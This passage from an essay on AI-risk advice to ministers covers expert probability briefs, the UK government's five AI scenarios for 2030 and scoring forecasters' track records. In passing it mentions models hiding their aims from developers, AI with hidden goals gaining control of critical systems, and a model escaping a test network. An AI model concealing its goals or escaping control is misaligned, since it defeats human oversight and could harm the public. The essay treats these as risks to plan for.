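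None of the ten experts believes 6% or 15.5%. An honest brief might read:

> Our ten members disagree about the chance of a catastrophe by 2036, mainly because they disagree about whether developers could detect a model that was hiding its aims. Five put the chance near 1% and five near 30%. We have low confidence in both figures, because nothing comparable has happened. Tests due in March may narrow the gap. If you would restrict these models at a risk of 10%, your decision depends on which group you find more convincing. All ten of us support compulsory incident reporting, which we think is justified even if the risk is 1%.

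The last sentence of the brief is probably the most useful to the minister. A measure is worth taking if the probability of the harm, multiplied by the harm the measure would prevent, is greater than its cost, so a threshold of 10% makes sense for a measure that costs a tenth of the harm it would prevent. Incident reporting is much cheaper than restricting models, so its threshold may be well below 1%, and the experts can support it without settling their disagreement. If the minister still insists on one number, the brief can give 15.5%, as long as it explains that this figure gives the two groups equal weight.

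### Acting before the evidence is clear

Ministers often treat low confidence as a reason to wait, but waiting can mean acting too late, as the UN panel warns in describing an "evidence dilemma". When the panel released its report, Yoshua Bengio said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). A minister could reasonably take that to mean a risk of 1% or of 50%, so a brief would need to add an estimate of the likelihood.

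Advisers can't remove the dilemma, but they can tell the minister what waiting would achieve. They should say when better evidence will arrive, what could go wrong in the meantime, and whether the government could reverse its decision. SAGE's advice on the five-week gaps between steps out of the third lockdown did some of this.

Whether to act on weak evidence depends heavily on how the developer releases the model. If the developer offers it only through its own service, it can switch the model off when a test goes badly. If it lets people download the model, nobody can recall the copies, so there is a stronger case for acting on weak evidence before the release. But acting early can cut off users, as the suspension of Fable and Mythos did, and a panel that raises several false alarms will find it harder to persuade ministers when the danger is real.

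### The UK's five AI scenarios

When advisers can't agree on probabilities, they can still help ministers prepare for several futures. In June 2026 the Government Office for Science published five scenarios for AI in 2030, which it developed with the AI Security Institute and the science department.

| Scenario | AI's abilities by 2030 | Main consequences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slow Burn | Better than people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Limited use; defences contain most harms |
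| Open Frontier | As in Slow Burn | Freely available models spread; attackers outpace defenders |
| Augmented Growth | Equal to most people at most cognitive tasks | An economic boom, with people still involved in most work |
| Transformation Economy | As in Augmented Growth | Widespread job losses; profits go mostly overseas |
| Take-Off | Better than experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | AI systems with hidden goals gain control over critical systems |

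A health department could use these scenarios to test a plan for AI to handle hospital appointments. The plan might work well in Augmented Growth but fail in Open Frontier, where cyberattacks are more common. Officials could then keep a manual backup in every hospital. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) lists recommended actions for departments, including working out what to measure to tell which future is approaching.

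McLean writes in the foreword that the scenarios "are not predictions". They also assume the UK government does nothing new, so ministers who quote Take-Off to justify a restriction could repeat the mistake of autumn 2020. If the restriction worked, critics would probably say the scientists had been wrong.

The office did not estimate how likely each scenario is, arguing that calculating probabilities cannot resolve uncertainty this deep. This seems right for the detailed scenarios, which can overlap or turn into one another. But a minister with a limited budget has to decide how much to spend preparing for each, and may treat all five as equally likely or plan for the one in the middle. The scenarios fall into three broad paths, in which AI progress slows, continues or takes off. The office could have asked its experts for a rough probability for each path and published the spread of answers.

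It did include some forecasts, though without numbers. In its key findings, it says that AI systems "will likely" work more autonomously by 2030 and that a few companies are expected to keep dominating the frontier. Readers could easily miss the change from hypothetical scenarios to forecasts.

The fastest scenario may also be too slow. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029. Lifland and colleagues now give a 35–65% chance of something similar before 2028. They may be wrong, but a set of scenarios meant to challenge policymakers' assumptions should include a future that some serious forecasters consider about as likely as not.

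### Keeping score

Recent forecasting errors are another reason to take the faster possibilities seriously. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and advances they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

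Todd's forecasts were also mostly too slow. One was that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

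But ministers shouldn't simply assume that everything will happen earlier than forecast. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median forecasts for several benchmarks were close. Forecasters expected 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. But they underestimated progress on Cybench, which tests hacking skills, by 20 percentage points. Most forecasters, including Todd, also correctly expected no large effects on jobs or economic growth by now, and ministers often care more about these effects than about test scores. The misses that Todd describes also aren't independent, because many forecasters failed to expect the same acceleration.

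An AI panel should publish a similar record of its own forecasts. The State of AI Report, a yearly industry review, has graded 69 of its predictions and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Most advisers do less than this, and JASON does not formally track what happens to its studies. But the report's 48% hit rate is hard to interpret without knowing how bold the predictions were.

A forecaster's record is easier to judge when the forecasts are given as probabilities. A standard measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Todd had given a 7% chance that AI would solve an open problem of the Millennium kind by the end of 2027, and now calls that estimate "woefully off". If a grader counts the event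 as having happened, the forecast scores 0.86, close to the worst possible score of 1. A minister could learn much more from an average over 50 forecasts than from one bad score. The panel should also say whether its errors leaned in one direction, and whether it did better than assuming that past trends would continue.

Someone outside the panel should grade its forecasts. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project graded his own 2021 essay, "What 2026 Looks Like", for Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. It is good that he did so publicly, but forecasters who grade their own work have to resist being generous about vague predictions. The panel should therefore fix the wording and date of each forecast in advance and publish all of them, including the embarrassing ones. It should list scenarios separately. If a minister acts on a conditional warning and so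 changes the conditions, the grader should cancel the forecast instead of counting it as a miss.

A panel can build a track record by forecasting events that should precede a catastrophe if its members are right, such as a model escaping a test network by a certain date. Catastrophes that happen once or never cannot provide that record. A good record would make the panel's warnings about catastrophe more credible, though it would not prove them.

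### The objection that numbers give false precision

Many scientists dislike putting numbers on such questions because a number looks more exact than the knowledge behind it. That is true of "15.5%", an average of ten round guesses, but rounding and ranges fix most of the problem. Budescu proposed giving each probability word a default range and letting scientists narrow it when the evidence was good enough, for example to "likely (65%–75%)". An AI panel could do the same, and could report an average of guesses as "about 15%".

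An adviser who writes "unlikely" on the climate panel's scale is still committing to a probability below 33%. If the brief leaves that figure out, the minister will assume a different one.

The objection is stronger when advisers have no basis for any estimate. They should then be free to decline to give a number and say what evidence they would need. But they should not write "unlikely" a few pages later, because that makes the same judgement in a form nobody can check.

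People also repeat numbers without their caveats, as the modellers found in 2020. A "30% chance of catastrophe" would make headlines the same day, and few people would read the annex. Advisers can't prevent this, but they can make the figure harder to quote alone by putting the condition and the disagreement in the same sentence: "If governments add no new safeguards, half of us put the chance of a catastrophe by 2036 at about 30%, and half at about 1%."
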